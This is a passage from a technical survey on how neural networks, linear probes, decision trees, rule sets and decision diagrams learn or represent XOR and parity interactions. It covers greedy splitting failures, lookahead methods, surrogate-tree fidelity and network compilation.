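In the signal-finding phase, the network's output is so small that the hidden units hardly affect each other's gradients. Many units independently amplify their weights on the relevant attributes. By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of all units point mainly in each of the four useful directions. These directions are (1,−1) and (−1,1) for units with positive output weights, and (1,1) and (−1,−1) for units with negative ones.

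In the signal-heavy phase, these units determine the output, and training balances them. The input combination that the network classifies with the smallest margin has the largest loss, so the units that support it grow fastest. Training both layers together also creates a feedback loop. A unit with a large output weight gets larger gradients on its incoming weights, and these in turn increase its output weight, so the useful units outgrow the others. If the irrelevant weights vanished and the balance were perfect, the network would compute a multiple of

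|s1 − s2| − |s1 + s2|

This is 2 if the attributes differ and −2 if they are equal. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs.

With d attributes, the network needs d times a power of log d examples, while kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, need about d². For 1,000 attributes, that means a thousand examples instead of a million, before constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't give usable values for these, so it shows how the requirement grows but not how many examples a particular network needs. It also assumes uniformly distributed signed attributes and large batches.

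Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extend the analysis to normally distributed attributes, where the label depends on whether x1 and x2 have the same sign. Some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes, so the proof cannot rely on a margin. Units that point in the same direction also grow at different rates. Braun and Imaizumi therefore follow four blocks of units, one for each direction, and show that the blocks stay nearly balanced even though individual units do not.

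The sample count is again d times a power of log d, but the guarantee on the loss is much weaker, proportional to 1/√(log log d). Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.62 for a million attributes and 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. The guarantee on the labels is more useful. The probability that the trained network correctly classifies a new input at least a fixed distance from the boundary approaches 1 as d grows, however small that distance is. In simulations, the only errors were extremely close to the boundary.

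### Delayed generalization

Both proofs give the network new examples at every step, so it can't memorize them. With a fixed training set, a network often fits the training examples long before it classifies new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. In 2023 Merrill and colleagues explained grokking on parity as a competition between a large subnetwork that fits the training data without generalizing and a small one that computes the rule and eventually takes over.

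Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested whether controlling the activity of hidden units shortens the delay. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and Leon trained each configuration 20 times on each of two tasks:

- In sparse parity, the label was the product of three out of 40 signed attributes. There were 1,000 training and 100 test examples.
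- In noisy XOR, the inputs came from four clusters in 40,000 dimensions, arranged in an XOR pattern. There were 200 training examples, with about 5% of the labels flipped, and 200 test examples with correct labels.

Leon switched seven mechanisms on and off and found that homeostasis and structural plasticity mattered most. Homeostasis makes a unit harder to activate if it is active on more than 12% of examples and easier if it is active on fewer. Structural plasticity keeps only the largest connection weights (the top 35% in the parity experiments).

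| Task | Mechanisms | Perfect on training data | Perfect on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity | none | epoch 70 | epoch 137 |
| Sparse parity | homeostasis and structural plasticity | epoch 19 | epoch 22 |
| Sparse parity | all seven | epoch 16 | epoch 18 |
| Noisy XOR | none | step 994 | not within 5,000 steps |
| Noisy XOR | all seven | step 219 | step 2,310 |

In the parity task, structural plasticity alone brought perfect test accuracy forward to epoch 43 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and homeostasis alone brought it forward to epoch 69. In the main XOR experiments, structural plasticity was set to keep all connections, so it had no effect. Every configuration that reached perfect test accuracy in those experiments used homeostasis. When Leon repeated the XOR experiments with 35% of the connections, all 12 configurations without homeostasis reached 90%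 test accuracy, and seven reached 100%. But with homeostasis on, removing connections usually delayed perfect accuracy.

The large differences are convincing, but a gap of one or two epochs means little, because the parity networks were all tested on the same 100 examples and the averages leave out runs that never reached the threshold. Ordinary training can solve tasks like noisy XOR, even though the plain network failed on it. In 2023 Xu and colleagues described ordinary networks that first memorized the flipped labels and later reached nearly optimal test accuracy.

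### Reading the interaction from a trained network

The most direct way to find the interaction in a small network is to write down each hidden unit's truth table. The table's second difference, multiplied by the unit's output weight, is the unit's exact contribution to the interaction in the score. If there are other attributes, this contribution may depend on their values, so one has to fix those values or average over them.

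Incoming weights are less reliable evidence. In the ReLU network for XOR, both hidden units have weights of 1 on both attributes, but only one of them contributes to the interaction. Ablation, which removes a unit to see what changes, can mislead too. Removing the interacting unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), turns XOR into OR, which is wrong on one input. Removing the additive unit, ReLU(x1 + x2), makes the label 0 everywhere, which is wrong on two. Accuracy therefore makes the additive unit look more important, even though the other unit contains the whole interaction. It makes more sense to measure the second difference, which becomes zero when the interacting unit is removed and stays at −2 when the additive unit is removed.

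Ablation is better at showing how many units a computation needs. Leon ranked the hidden units of the parity networks by the size of their incoming weights and counted how many of the top units were needed to reproduce the whole network's decisions. In the network with only homeostasis and structural plasticity, about seven of the 1,000 units were enough. The hand-built network needs three, so seven is fairly close to the minimum.

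The computation can also be spread over every unit. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 100 binary inputs, three of which were 1 at a time, to output the AND of every pair. There are 4,950 pairs but only 1,000 hidden units, so the pairs had to share units. The incoming weights of each unit settled on two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes: A has the positive weight on both, B1 only on x1, B2 only on x2 and C on neither. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, their truth tables are:

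| x1 | x2 | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AND is 4·(A − B1 − B2 + C). The other inputs add noise, but each class contains many units, so the noise largely averages out. No single unit is responsible for any one pair, and removing a unit would slightly worsen all 4,950 outputs. This solution appeared only when few inputs were 1 at a time. When ten or more were 1, the network sometimes learned an additive score of about 0.4·(x1 + x2), which contains no interaction.

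### Networks with certified logic

Another approach is to find the logic first and build the network from it, the reverse of compiling a trained network into logic. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this with an algorithm called MACCHIATO. It starts from some of the rows of a truth table and repeats these steps:

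1. Estimate how often changing each attribute changes the label, using pairs of observed rows that differ in only that attribute.
2. Select a few of the most influential attributes and average over the rest.
3. Use ESPRESSO, an established program for simplifying logical formulas, to find a compact formula in the selected attributes.
4. Combine this formula with the previous ones by XOR, and continue with the rows that are still wrong.

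XOR is a natural way to combine the formulas because it flips the prediction exactly where the new formula is 1. The algorithm then replaces every AND, OR and XOR gate with a small group of ReLUs that computes the same function exactly. The two-unit ReLU network for XOR could replace each XOR gate.

The certificate guarantees that the network and the circuit agree on every input. It covers groups of units and does not assign a meaning to each unit. It also doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right about rows missing from the data. A separate statistical bound covers those rows, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observed rows. The bound requires that the remaining errors at each stage depend on at most log2(n) of the n attributes, and that the algorithm can identify those attributes.

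Step 1 suits parity well, since changing any relevant attribute always changes the label. But suitable pairs of rows are hard to find. In a truth table with 20 attributes, 1,000 random rows contain only about half a pair per attribute on average. This may partly explain the mixed experimental results. MACCHIATO's networks beat conventionally trained ones of the same depth and width in several settings with little data, but did worse in others.

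### Linear probes

Nobody can write down a truth table for every unit in a large network, so researchers often use linear probes instead. A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to another network's activations, which are the outputs of its units. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. If the probe is accurate, the property it predicts is linearly readable at that point in the network.

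Suppose that two binary properties of the input, a and b, each add a fixed vector to the activations. Any weighted sum of the activations is then additive in a and b, so the four contradictory inequalities for XOR apply to the probe as well. A probe can read a XOR b only if the network has already combined a and b non-additively. The score to beat is 75%, since a probe that computes OR is right on three of the four combinations. (This assumes that they are equally frequent.)

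In 2024 the researcher Sam Marks set out to disprove the claim that probes can read such XORs from a language model's activations even when the XORs have no obvious use to the model. Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, on 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then fitted probes to the activations at the final full stop. A probe could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" almost perfectly, even though this XOR seems useless. The same was true of every other XOR that Marks tried.

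Memorization is an unlikely explanation. Each statement and its negation had the same name in front, so their XOR labels were opposite. A probe that had memorized a statement would tend to misclassify its negation in the test data. But the result may not hold for every model. In another researcher's preliminary attempt to repeat it with a different model and product reviews, probes predicted the separate properties with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach without any interaction between the properties.

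There are several explanations of why XORs might be readable:

- They could arise by chance because the activations have so many dimensions. Marks rejected this after repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, although XORs did become readable in someone else's simulation with small random networks.
- The model may compute a slightly differently when b is present, for instance because the two compete for the same units. Any systematic difference of this kind could be enough for a probe.
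- The model may track many other properties that correlate with "a and b", and a probe could combine them.
- The model may compute many XORs in advance because some will be useful later. XOR with "not" is a plausible candidate, since "not" reverses the meaning of a statement.

The network that Newgas trained supports the idea that XOR can arise as a side effect. It learned only AND, but the truth tables of its four classes of units are linearly independent, so suitable weights can produce any function of the two inputs. For example, XOR is (20/3)·(B1 + B2 − 2C). A network that needs one kind of interaction can thus make the others readable without being trained to do so. This evidence comes from a toy model and does not show that LLaMA's XORs have the same origin.

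Marks was also puzzled that probes generalize as well as they do, given that XORs are readable. If b is always 0 in the training data, a and a XOR b are identical there, so a probe for a might pick up both equally. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%. Real probes usually do better than that. For example, a truth probe that Marks fitted to the "Alice:" statements also worked on the "Bob:" statements, though probes fitted to plain statements did less well on negated ones.

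Newgas's explanation is that reading XOR takes different and larger weights. Reading x1 from the four classes requires 4A + (8/3)·B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)·C. The squares of these weights sum to 46, compared with 267 for XOR, so training a probe to have small weights favours x1. We can check this with one noise-free unit per class. If x2 is always 0 in the training data, the probe with the widest margin is 2A + 2B1 − B2 − C, with a threshold of 0.35. It gives 0.1 when x1 is 0 and 0.6 when x1 is 1. When x2 is 1, which never occurs in the training data, the scores are 0.15 and 0.5, so the probe still classifies x1 correctly.

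If the XORs of a few prominent properties are readable, it does not follow that all XORs are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence that a network represents one property linearly does not show that it represents another that way, and lists properties that networks represent non-linearly. A theorem by Forster implies that making every XOR of n properties readable, including XORs of three or more, takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each layer, enough for at most 24 properties.

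## Decision trees, as classifiers and as summaries of other models

A very small decision tree can compute XOR, which no linear threshold can do. A decision tree tests one attribute at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which assigns the label. Its depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the first test (the root) to a leaf. Trees are popular as classifiers and as summaries of less readable models because anyone can follow such a path. For XOR, however, the usual algorithms for growing a tree have no basis for choosing the right first test.

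### Recognising exclusive-or in a tree

This tree has depth 2 and computes XOR:

- If x1 = 0, test x2:
  - x2 = 0: label 0
  - x2 = 1: label 1
- If x1 = 1, test x2:
  - x2 = 0: label 1
  - x2 = 1: label 0

A decision tree for exclusive-or that splits on x1 first tests x2 in both branches, with the labels reversed between them. A tree for AND needs to test x2 only when x1 is 1, because the label is already certain when x1 is 0.

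The same attribute appearing on both branches is not enough to show whether two attributes interact. If size and location interacted in the house prices, a tree would test size in both good and bad locations, and big houses would cost more in both. The second difference of the four leaf values measures the interaction. It is the price gap between big and small houses in good locations minus the same gap in bad ones.

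The XOR pattern can also appear lower in the tree. If the root tests an irrelevant attribute x3, each branch needs a complete XOR tree, so there are eight leaves instead of four. A reader who takes the root for the most important attribute will then pick the only one of the three that has no effect on the class.

A decision tree for parity of n attributes needs 2^n leaves. If some path skipped an attribute, changing that attribute would flip the correct label but lead to the same leaf, so every path must test all n. For ten attributes, the tree needs 1,024 leaves, whereas a network needs only ten hidden ReLUs. If every path stopped one test early, each leaf would be right for only half of its inputs.

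### Zero gain at the root

Finding the best tree of a given depth is computationally hard, so most programs use greedy splitting. They choose the split that gives the largest immediate improvement, divide the data, and repeat in each part. The standard algorithm of this kind is CART, published in 1984.

Information gain, the reduction in entropy, is a common measure of how much a split helps. If a share p of the examples has label 1, the entropy is −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p) bits. It is 1 bit for an even mixture and 0 if all labels are the same. The gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the parts, weighted by the number of examples in each.

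For XOR with equally frequent inputs, the entropy at the root is 1 bit. Splitting on x1 produces two halves with evenly mixed labels, so the average entropy is still 1 bit and the information gain is zero. The same is true of x2. But after a split on x1, splitting both halves on x2 makes every leaf pure, and the gain is 1 bit.

| Label | Gain of x1 at the root | Gain of x2 at the root | Gain of x2 after a split on x1 |
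|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, with x2 = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last row shows the case where a biased coin gave x1 a main effect. Greedy splitting handles this case, so whether it fails depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the rule.

A program that splits only when there is a gain will return a single leaf for XOR with equally frequent inputs. A program that splits even without a gain will succeed if x1 and x2 are the only attributes, because splitting on both, in either order, separates the classes, but irrelevant attributes are a more serious problem.

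In a finite sample, few gains are exactly zero, because most columns match the label slightly more or less than half the time by chance. In signed coding, the label times s1 is −s2, so the apparent correlation between x1 and the label only reflects how unevenly x2 is distributed in the sample. This noise is as large as that in an irrelevant column. With 100 examples and 100 attributes, the best column will typically match the label or its opposite on 63 or 64 examples, and the chance that this column is x1 or x2 is about 2%. A larger sample shrinks all these gains alike, so the chance stays at about 2%.

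After an irrelevant split, each part contains the same XOR with about half as many examples, and the next choice is just as random. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, turned this argument into a proof. They compare the tree with one grown on the same data without the column for x1. In those data the label is a fair coin toss, unrelated to any remaining column, so the tree chooses its splits completely at random. The original tree makes the same choices until it picks x1. The same comparison works for x2. For any given input, the probability that its path ever tests x1 or x2 is therefore at most

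2·(log2(n) + 2)/(d − 1)

where n is the number of examples and d the number of attributes. With 1,000 attributes, this is 2.4% for 1,000 examples and only 4.4% for a million.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2025), in *Breiman meets Bellman*, describe the same failure for continuous attributes. Their points are spread evenly over a square, and diagonally opposite quadrants have the same label. No first cut parallel to a side helps separate the labels, so its position is arbitrary. The next cuts are at right angles to the first and run through the middle of the square. If the first cut is at position v between 0 and 1, the depth-2 tree misclassifies a share |v − 1/2| of the points, which averages 25% if all positions are equally likely. The real average may be higher, since Tan and colleagues cite a 2022 result that greedy trees tend to cut near the edges when there is no signal.

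### The merged-staircase property

A main effect can make greedy splitting work if it leads the tree to the right attributes. This happens when the function has the merged-staircase property, which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues introduced in 2022 in work on neural networks. A function has this property if the products in its Fourier expansion, which is a weighted sum of products of signed attributes, can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new attribute.

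The function s1 + s2 + s1·s2·s3 has the property because each term introduces only one new attribute. The attribute s3 has no main effect and no pairwise interactions, but a greedy tree can find it after splitting on s1 and s2. XOR lacks the property because its only product, s1·s2, introduces two attributes at once, so a greedy tree can detect either one only after splitting on the other.

Tan and colleagues consider functions that depend on a fixed number of the d attributes, with all inputs equally frequent. They prove that the number of examples a greedy tree needs typically grows only as log d if the function has the property, but that it grows exponentially with d if the function lacks it. The tree that fits the data best, among all trees of sufficient depth, needs only about log d examples in either case. The data therefore contain enough information to learn XOR, but the greedy search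 doesn't use it. With 101 attributes and eight million examples, the expected squared error of a greedy tree on XOR is still at least half that of a constant prediction.

The word "typically" allows for exceptions. The function s1 + s2 + s1·s2 + s2·s3 has the property, but when s1 is −1, the second and third terms cancel and leave −1 + s2·s3. A greedy tree that splits on s1 first then has to fit an XOR on that branch. Tan and colleagues set such cases aside because randomly chosen coefficients almost never cancel exactly. That is reasonable for numerical functions but less so for logical rules, whose coefficients are simple fractions. Even when terms can cancel, the tree may avoid the problem. In s1 + 2·s2 + 2·s1·s2 + s2·s3, setting s1 to −1 cancels the same two terms, but with enough data the tree splits on s2 first.

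The change between the two classes of functions is gradual. A tree needs at least about 1/α² examples to learn α·s1 + s2 + s1·s2·s3 when α is small, because it must detect the weak main effect of s1 before it can find the three-way interaction. In simulations with 10 to 50 attributes, adding 0.02·s1 to s1·s2 removed the exponential growth, although the extra term contributes only 0.04% of the variance.

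Even AND takes many examples to learn when it has many attributes. Each main effect in an AND of k attributes has a coefficient of 1/2^k, so a greedy tree needs roughly 4^k examples, compared with 2^k for the best tree. For k = 10, that is about a million instead of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

All of this assumes independent binary attributes that each equal 1 half the time. Tan and colleagues admit that this is unlikely to describe any real dataset. Greedy splitting may succeed when 0 and 1 are not equally frequent, as in the biased-coin example.

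### Forests, boosting and neural networks

Random forests don't solve the problem. A forest averages many trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data, and allows only a random selection of attributes at each split. This makes the trees differ, but the algorithm still scores attributes one at a time. Tan and colleagues' lower bound therefore extends to forests, provided the labels are bounded, as they always are in classification. The bound also holds for any splitting criterion that depends only on the label and a single attribute, so replacing entropy with another such measure doesn't help.

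Boosting fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Trees with two or more levels can represent XOR, but their root splits have the same zero gain, so boosting depends on some tree choosing x1 or x2 by chance. The proof does not cover boosting, and some tree is quite likely to make such a split when there are few attributes and many trees. Kohler and colleagues found that boosting less greedy trees gave better models than boosting CART trees on their benchmark data, but this does not show that XOR-like interactions were the reason.

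How trees compare with neural networks depends on how the networks are trained. In the setting Abbe and colleagues studied, with a very wide hidden layer, tiny steps and one new example per step, the merged-staircase property also determines whether a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Other training procedures do better, such as the one in Glasgow's proof, which learns XOR from roughly d examples. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Kou and others that a variant of gradient descent learns parity of k attributes from roughly d^(k−1) examples. For three relevant attributes out of 100, this is 10,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. But trees can have the advantage on functions with the merged-staircase property, where trees need only about log d examples and networks trained by gradient descent need more if a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues is true.

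### Looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is lookahead, which judges a split by the tree that can follow it. If x1 is the root of an XOR tree, splitting on x2 next leaves no errors, but if the root is an irrelevant attribute, half the inputs are still misclassified after the second split. Comparing whole depth-2 trees thus finds x1 or x2, but it requires trying every attribute below every other one.

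An algorithm that searches L levels exhaustively and then continues greedily can find parity of L + 1 attributes, but with L + 2 the greedy part is left with an XOR. The GUIDE algorithm tests pairs of attributes when choosing a split, so it can find XOR but not parity of three attributes. One could also test larger products, but Tan and colleagues put the computation for each split at n·d^k for products of up to k attributes. They also report that Bayesian tree methods, which change the tree at random instead of growing it once from the top, become greedier as the amount of data grows and have trouble with XOR too.

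*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, which tries all combinations of splits down to a chosen depth and completes each one with greedy subtrees. It then keeps the best upper part and replaces its greedy subtrees with optimal ones. This works because good trees tend to be greedy near the leaves. On a bike-rental dataset, with a depth limit of five and two levels of lookahead, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while an optimal solver took about 1,000 seconds to reach a similar loss. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks one level ahead at each node and usually took about a second.

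Babbar and colleagues prove that LicketySPLIT can be far more accurate than a greedy tree, using an example based on XOR. The label is almost always x1 XOR the majority vote of a group of other attributes. In the few remaining cases, the label is the majority vote of a second group, the decoys. Only the decoys have any gain at the root, so a greedy tree splits on them and does little better than chance. LicketySPLIT also tries x1 as the root. Splitting on x1 makes the first group informative, so LicketySPLIT classifies nearly every case correctly.

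*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound to shorten the search. Moving the root's threshold past m examples changes the number of errors of the best possible tree with that root by at most m. If a threshold leads to 50 more errors than the best tree found so far, the algorithm can skip every threshold within 50 examples of it. The algorithm completes each candidate root with greedy subtrees, keeps the best and then repeats the procedure for the subtrees further down. At depth 2 the result is optimal, because each subtree has only one split and all single splits are easy to check. For deeper trees the skipping is only a heuristic, but the result never makes more training errors than the greedy tree the algorithm starts from.

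The benchmark dataset Monks-problems-1 illustrates the effect of lookahead. Its label is positive if two attributes are equal or a third has a particular value. Equality extends the complement of XOR to attributes with more than two values. At depth 4, the greedy tree fell 16% short of the optimum. The method of Zou and colleagues reduced this gap to 2.5%, and a version with two levels of lookahead reduced it to 0.07%.

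In the square used by Kohler and colleagues, the greedy tree contains the right first cut, but one level too low. Their algorithm therefore runs CART and tries every split in the resulting tree as the root. On the "segment" dataset, this raised the training accuracy of depth-3 trees from 57.4% to 87.9%, close to the optimum of 88.7%, while examining about 16,000 candidate splits instead of two million. But the algorithm can only try splits that the greedy tree contains. With hundreds of irrelevant attributes, the bound by Tan and colleagues implies that splits on x1 and x2 will rarely be among them.

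### What lookahead gains in practice

The usual objection is that this extra work gains very little. Babbar and colleagues cite two comparisons in which optimal trees were on average only one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, although the gap reached ten points on some datasets. They also report that in 1995 Murthy and Salzberg found cases where lookahead produced a substantially worse tree than greedy splitting. Those older methods used lookahead to optimize a heuristic such as entropy, whereas SPLIT minimizes the finished tree's errors plus a penalty for its size. Babbar and colleagues prove that, under the same constraints, SPLIT cannot do worse than a greedy tree by that measure.

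The guarantee applies only to the training data. On new data, the results of Zou and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues are mixed:

| Data | Depth | Test accuracy, greedy | Test accuracy, less greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avila (Zou and colleagues) | 8 | 74.9% | 91.5% |
| Htru (Zou and colleagues) | 8 | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| 51 small datasets (Zou and colleagues) | 8 | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| 25 datasets, with tuning against overfitting (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 85.4% | 86.3% |
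| KDD 1999 (Kohler and colleagues) | 10 | 91.29% | 91.30% |

On the 51 small datasets, the less greedy trees had higher training accuracy (98.6% against 96.7%), so they had overfitted. On Htru, the search took almost an hour, compared with less than a tenth of a second for CART. Zou and colleagues recommend starting with CART and using their method only if it improves accuracy on held-out data.

Across their eight larger datasets, the average gain at depth 8 was 3.7 points, but nearly all of it came from three datasets. This is roughly what we would expect if strong XOR-like interactions are rare but harmful to accuracy when present, although a large gain can have other causes. Avila, which had by far the largest gain, has 12 classes, and a greedy tree can also lose accuracy by using its few splits to separate one class at a time. The average over unrelated datasets is little guide to whether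 a particular interaction is present, so anyone who suspects one should test for it directly.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree is a tree fitted to another model's outputs to explain that model. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. Whoever builds the surrogate can query the model on as many inputs as they like, but extra queries only make the estimates of the gains more precise. For XOR with uniform inputs, the gains at the root are exactly zero, so more queries don't help choose the first split.

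One example is a model with four binary attributes and uniformly distributed inputs. It returns x4 when x3 is 0, and x1 XOR x2 when x3 is 1. All 16 possible inputs are available, so there is no sampling error.

| Attribute | Gain at the root | Gain after a split on x4 | Inputs on which changing it changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| x3 | 0 | 0.31 | 50% |
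| x4 | 0.19 | – | 50% |

A greedy surrogate splits on x4 first, because x4 equals the output on 75% of inputs and no other attribute has any gain. It then splits both branches on x3. The two leaves with x3 = 0 are always right. The two with x3 = 1 contain evenly mixed outputs, so they are right half the time whatever labels they assign. Each pair of leaves covers half the inputs, so the overall fidelity is 75%. The tree does not use x1 or x2, although each affects the output on as many inputs as x4 does.

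Fidelity would look even better, at 95%, if x3 were 1 for only a tenth of the inputs, but the surrogate would still do no better than chance on that tenth. Reporting fidelity separately for each leaf exposes the problem in this tree, but not in every tree. If the surrogate stopped after the split on x4, both leaves would have a fidelity of 75%, and these figures would not show that the errors occur when x3 is 1.

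Lookahead alone does not help at depth 2, because no tree of that depth has a fidelity above 75%. The XOR tree for x1 and x2 also reaches 75%. It is always right when x3 is 1 and right half the time when x3 is 0, while the greedy surrogate has the opposite pattern. Equally faithful summaries can therefore describe different parts of a model.

One response is to look at many good trees instead of one. RESPLIT, an extension of SPLIT, approximates the set of all trees whose loss is close to the minimum. Babbar and colleagues used it on ordinary training data to measure each attribute's importance across the whole set. The resulting importances correlated at 0.93 or more with those computed from the full set, and on the bike-rental data the computation took about three minutes instead of four hours. Applied to the four-attribute model, this approach would find both the x4 tree and the XOR tree.

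At depth 3 the search method matters again. The best tree tests x3 first, then x4 on one side and x1 and x2 on the other, giving six leaves and perfect fidelity. The greedy tree still starts with x4 and x3. When x3 is 1, it needs both x1 and x2 but has room for only one of them, so its fidelity stays at 75%. With a fourth level it can reach perfect fidelity if the search allows splits without gain, but it then needs ten leaves.

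Changing which inputs are queried can help when adding more queries does not. The last column of the table, which comes from querying the model on pairs of inputs that differ in a single attribute, shows that all four attributes matter. Ghoukasian and Kratsios had to find such pairs in existing data, but anyone with access to the model can create them. Another option is to query the model on unequally distributed inputs. If x2 is 1 in 90% of the queries, x1 has a gain of 0.53 bits in the branch where x3 = 1, so greedy splitting can continue correctly. The fidelity of the finished tree should then be calculated with the original frequencies.

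### Exact conversion of a network into a tree

A surrogate tree is approximate because someone has chosen its size in advance. It is also possible to convert a ReLU network into a tree that gives the same output for every input. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the output of a network with one hidden layer is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes. A tree can therefore test which units are active and store the appropriate sum in each leaf. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the tree is:

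- If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, output 0.
- Otherwise, test whether x1 + x2 ≤ 1:
  - If so, output x1 + x2.
  - If not, output 2 − x1 − x2.

The conversion is exact between the four binary inputs too.

The drawback is that the tests are no longer about single attributes. The tests can still be easy to understand when the network is built by hand. The parity network with n hidden units becomes a tree with only n + 1 leaves, because its tests check whether more than 0, 1, 2 and so on of the attributes are 1. For ten attributes that is 11 leaves, compared with 1,024 for a tree that tests one attribute at a time. In a trained network, each test usually involves a different weighted sum of all the attributes, and h hidden units can produce up to 2^h leaves. Such a tree reproduces the network exactly but is no easier to read than the network.

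Any classifier over binary attributes can be represented exactly by a tree with single-attribute tests, since one can write out its truth table. The size of the smallest such tree depends on the function, not on the network that computes it. If a network with 40 attributes and 1,000 hidden units computes parity of three of the attributes, a tree with eight leaves describes it completely. It is harder to establish that the tree matches the network on every input. If the two agree on 1,000 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of all inputs. But 40 binary attributes have about a trillion combinations, so this still allows about three billion disagreements. Proving exact agreement requires checking every combination or reasoning about the network's weights.

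Even then, the tree may be too large to print. A tree for the parity of 20 attributes needs more than a million leaves, most of them in identical subtrees repeated on different branches. Decision diagrams avoid this repetition by letting branches share a subtree.

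## Exclusive-or in rules, decision diagrams and logical explanations

A decision diagram for the parity of 20 attributes has 39 decision nodes, while a decision tree for the same function has more than a million leaves. How complicated an interaction looks therefore depends partly on how it is represented.

### Parity as a set of rules

Many classifiers that people can read are sets of if-then rules. Suppose that every rule assigns label 1, and that inputs matching no rule get label 0. AND then needs one rule and XOR needs two. Parity of three attributes needs four:

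- If x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the label is 1.
- If x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, the label is 1.
- If x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, the label is 1.
- If x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, the label is 1.

Each rule for parity has to test every attribute, as each path in a decision tree for parity does, so it covers only one input. Parity of n attributes therefore needs 2^(n−1) rules with n conditions each. For ten attributes that is 512 rules, one for each row in half of the truth table.

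In logic, an implicant is a combination of attribute values that guarantees label 1. It is a prime implicant if dropping any of the values would remove the guarantee. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, give parity as an example of a function that can have exponentially more prime implicants than its representation has parts. Parity isn't the worst case, since some functions have more prime implicants than inputs with label 1.

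The prime implicants also provide a test for interactions. In XOR, x1 = 1 appears in one of them and x1 = 0 in the other. Whenever an attribute appears with both values, changing it from 0 to 1 switches the label on for some inputs and off for others. An additive score with a threshold can't do this, because raising an attribute from 0 to 1 always changes the score by the same amount. The test misses some interactions, such as those in "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4", where every attribute appears with only one value but no additive score with a threshold computes the function.

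The interaction is harder to see in an ordered list, where the first matching rule decides. XOR can then look like this:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the label is 0.
2. Otherwise, if x1 = 1, the label is 1.
3. Otherwise, if x2 = 1, the label is 1.
4. Otherwise, the label is 0.

Rules 2 and 3 look like main effects. Read on its own, each would be right for only half of the inputs it covers.

### Parity as a decision diagram

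An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) resembles a decision tree that tests the attributes in the same order on every path, but several branches can lead to the same node. The following diagram computes the parity of three attributes, starting at node A:

| Node | Test | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | go to B | go to C |
| B | x2 | go to D | go to E |
| C | x2 | go to E | go to D |
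| D | x3 | label 0 | label 1 |
| E | x3 | label 1 | label 0 |

Inputs with an even number of ones so far reach B or D, and those with an odd number reach C or E. Nothing else about the earlier attributes matters, so the diagram needs one node for x1 and two for each later attribute, or 2n − 1 in total. The interaction shows up as a crossing, where B and C lead to the same two nodes but for opposite values of the attribute they test.

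A classifier with strong interactions can have a smaller decision diagram than one whose log-odds contain none. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) converted a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, into a decision diagram with 630 nodes. Naive Bayes treats the attributes as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a sum of one term per vote and contain no interactions. A diagram for the parity of 16 attributes, which is a pure interaction of order 16, needs only 31 nodes.

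### Compiling one neuron

Converting a classifier into an equivalent diagram or logical circuit is known as compiling it. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, begin with a single neuron that has binary inputs and a threshold. In the notation used here, their example outputs 1 if

1.15·x1 + 0.95·x2 − 1.05·x3 ≥ 0.52

The compilation goes through the inputs in order:

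1. After x1 and x2, the sum is 0, 0.95, 1.15 or 2.10.
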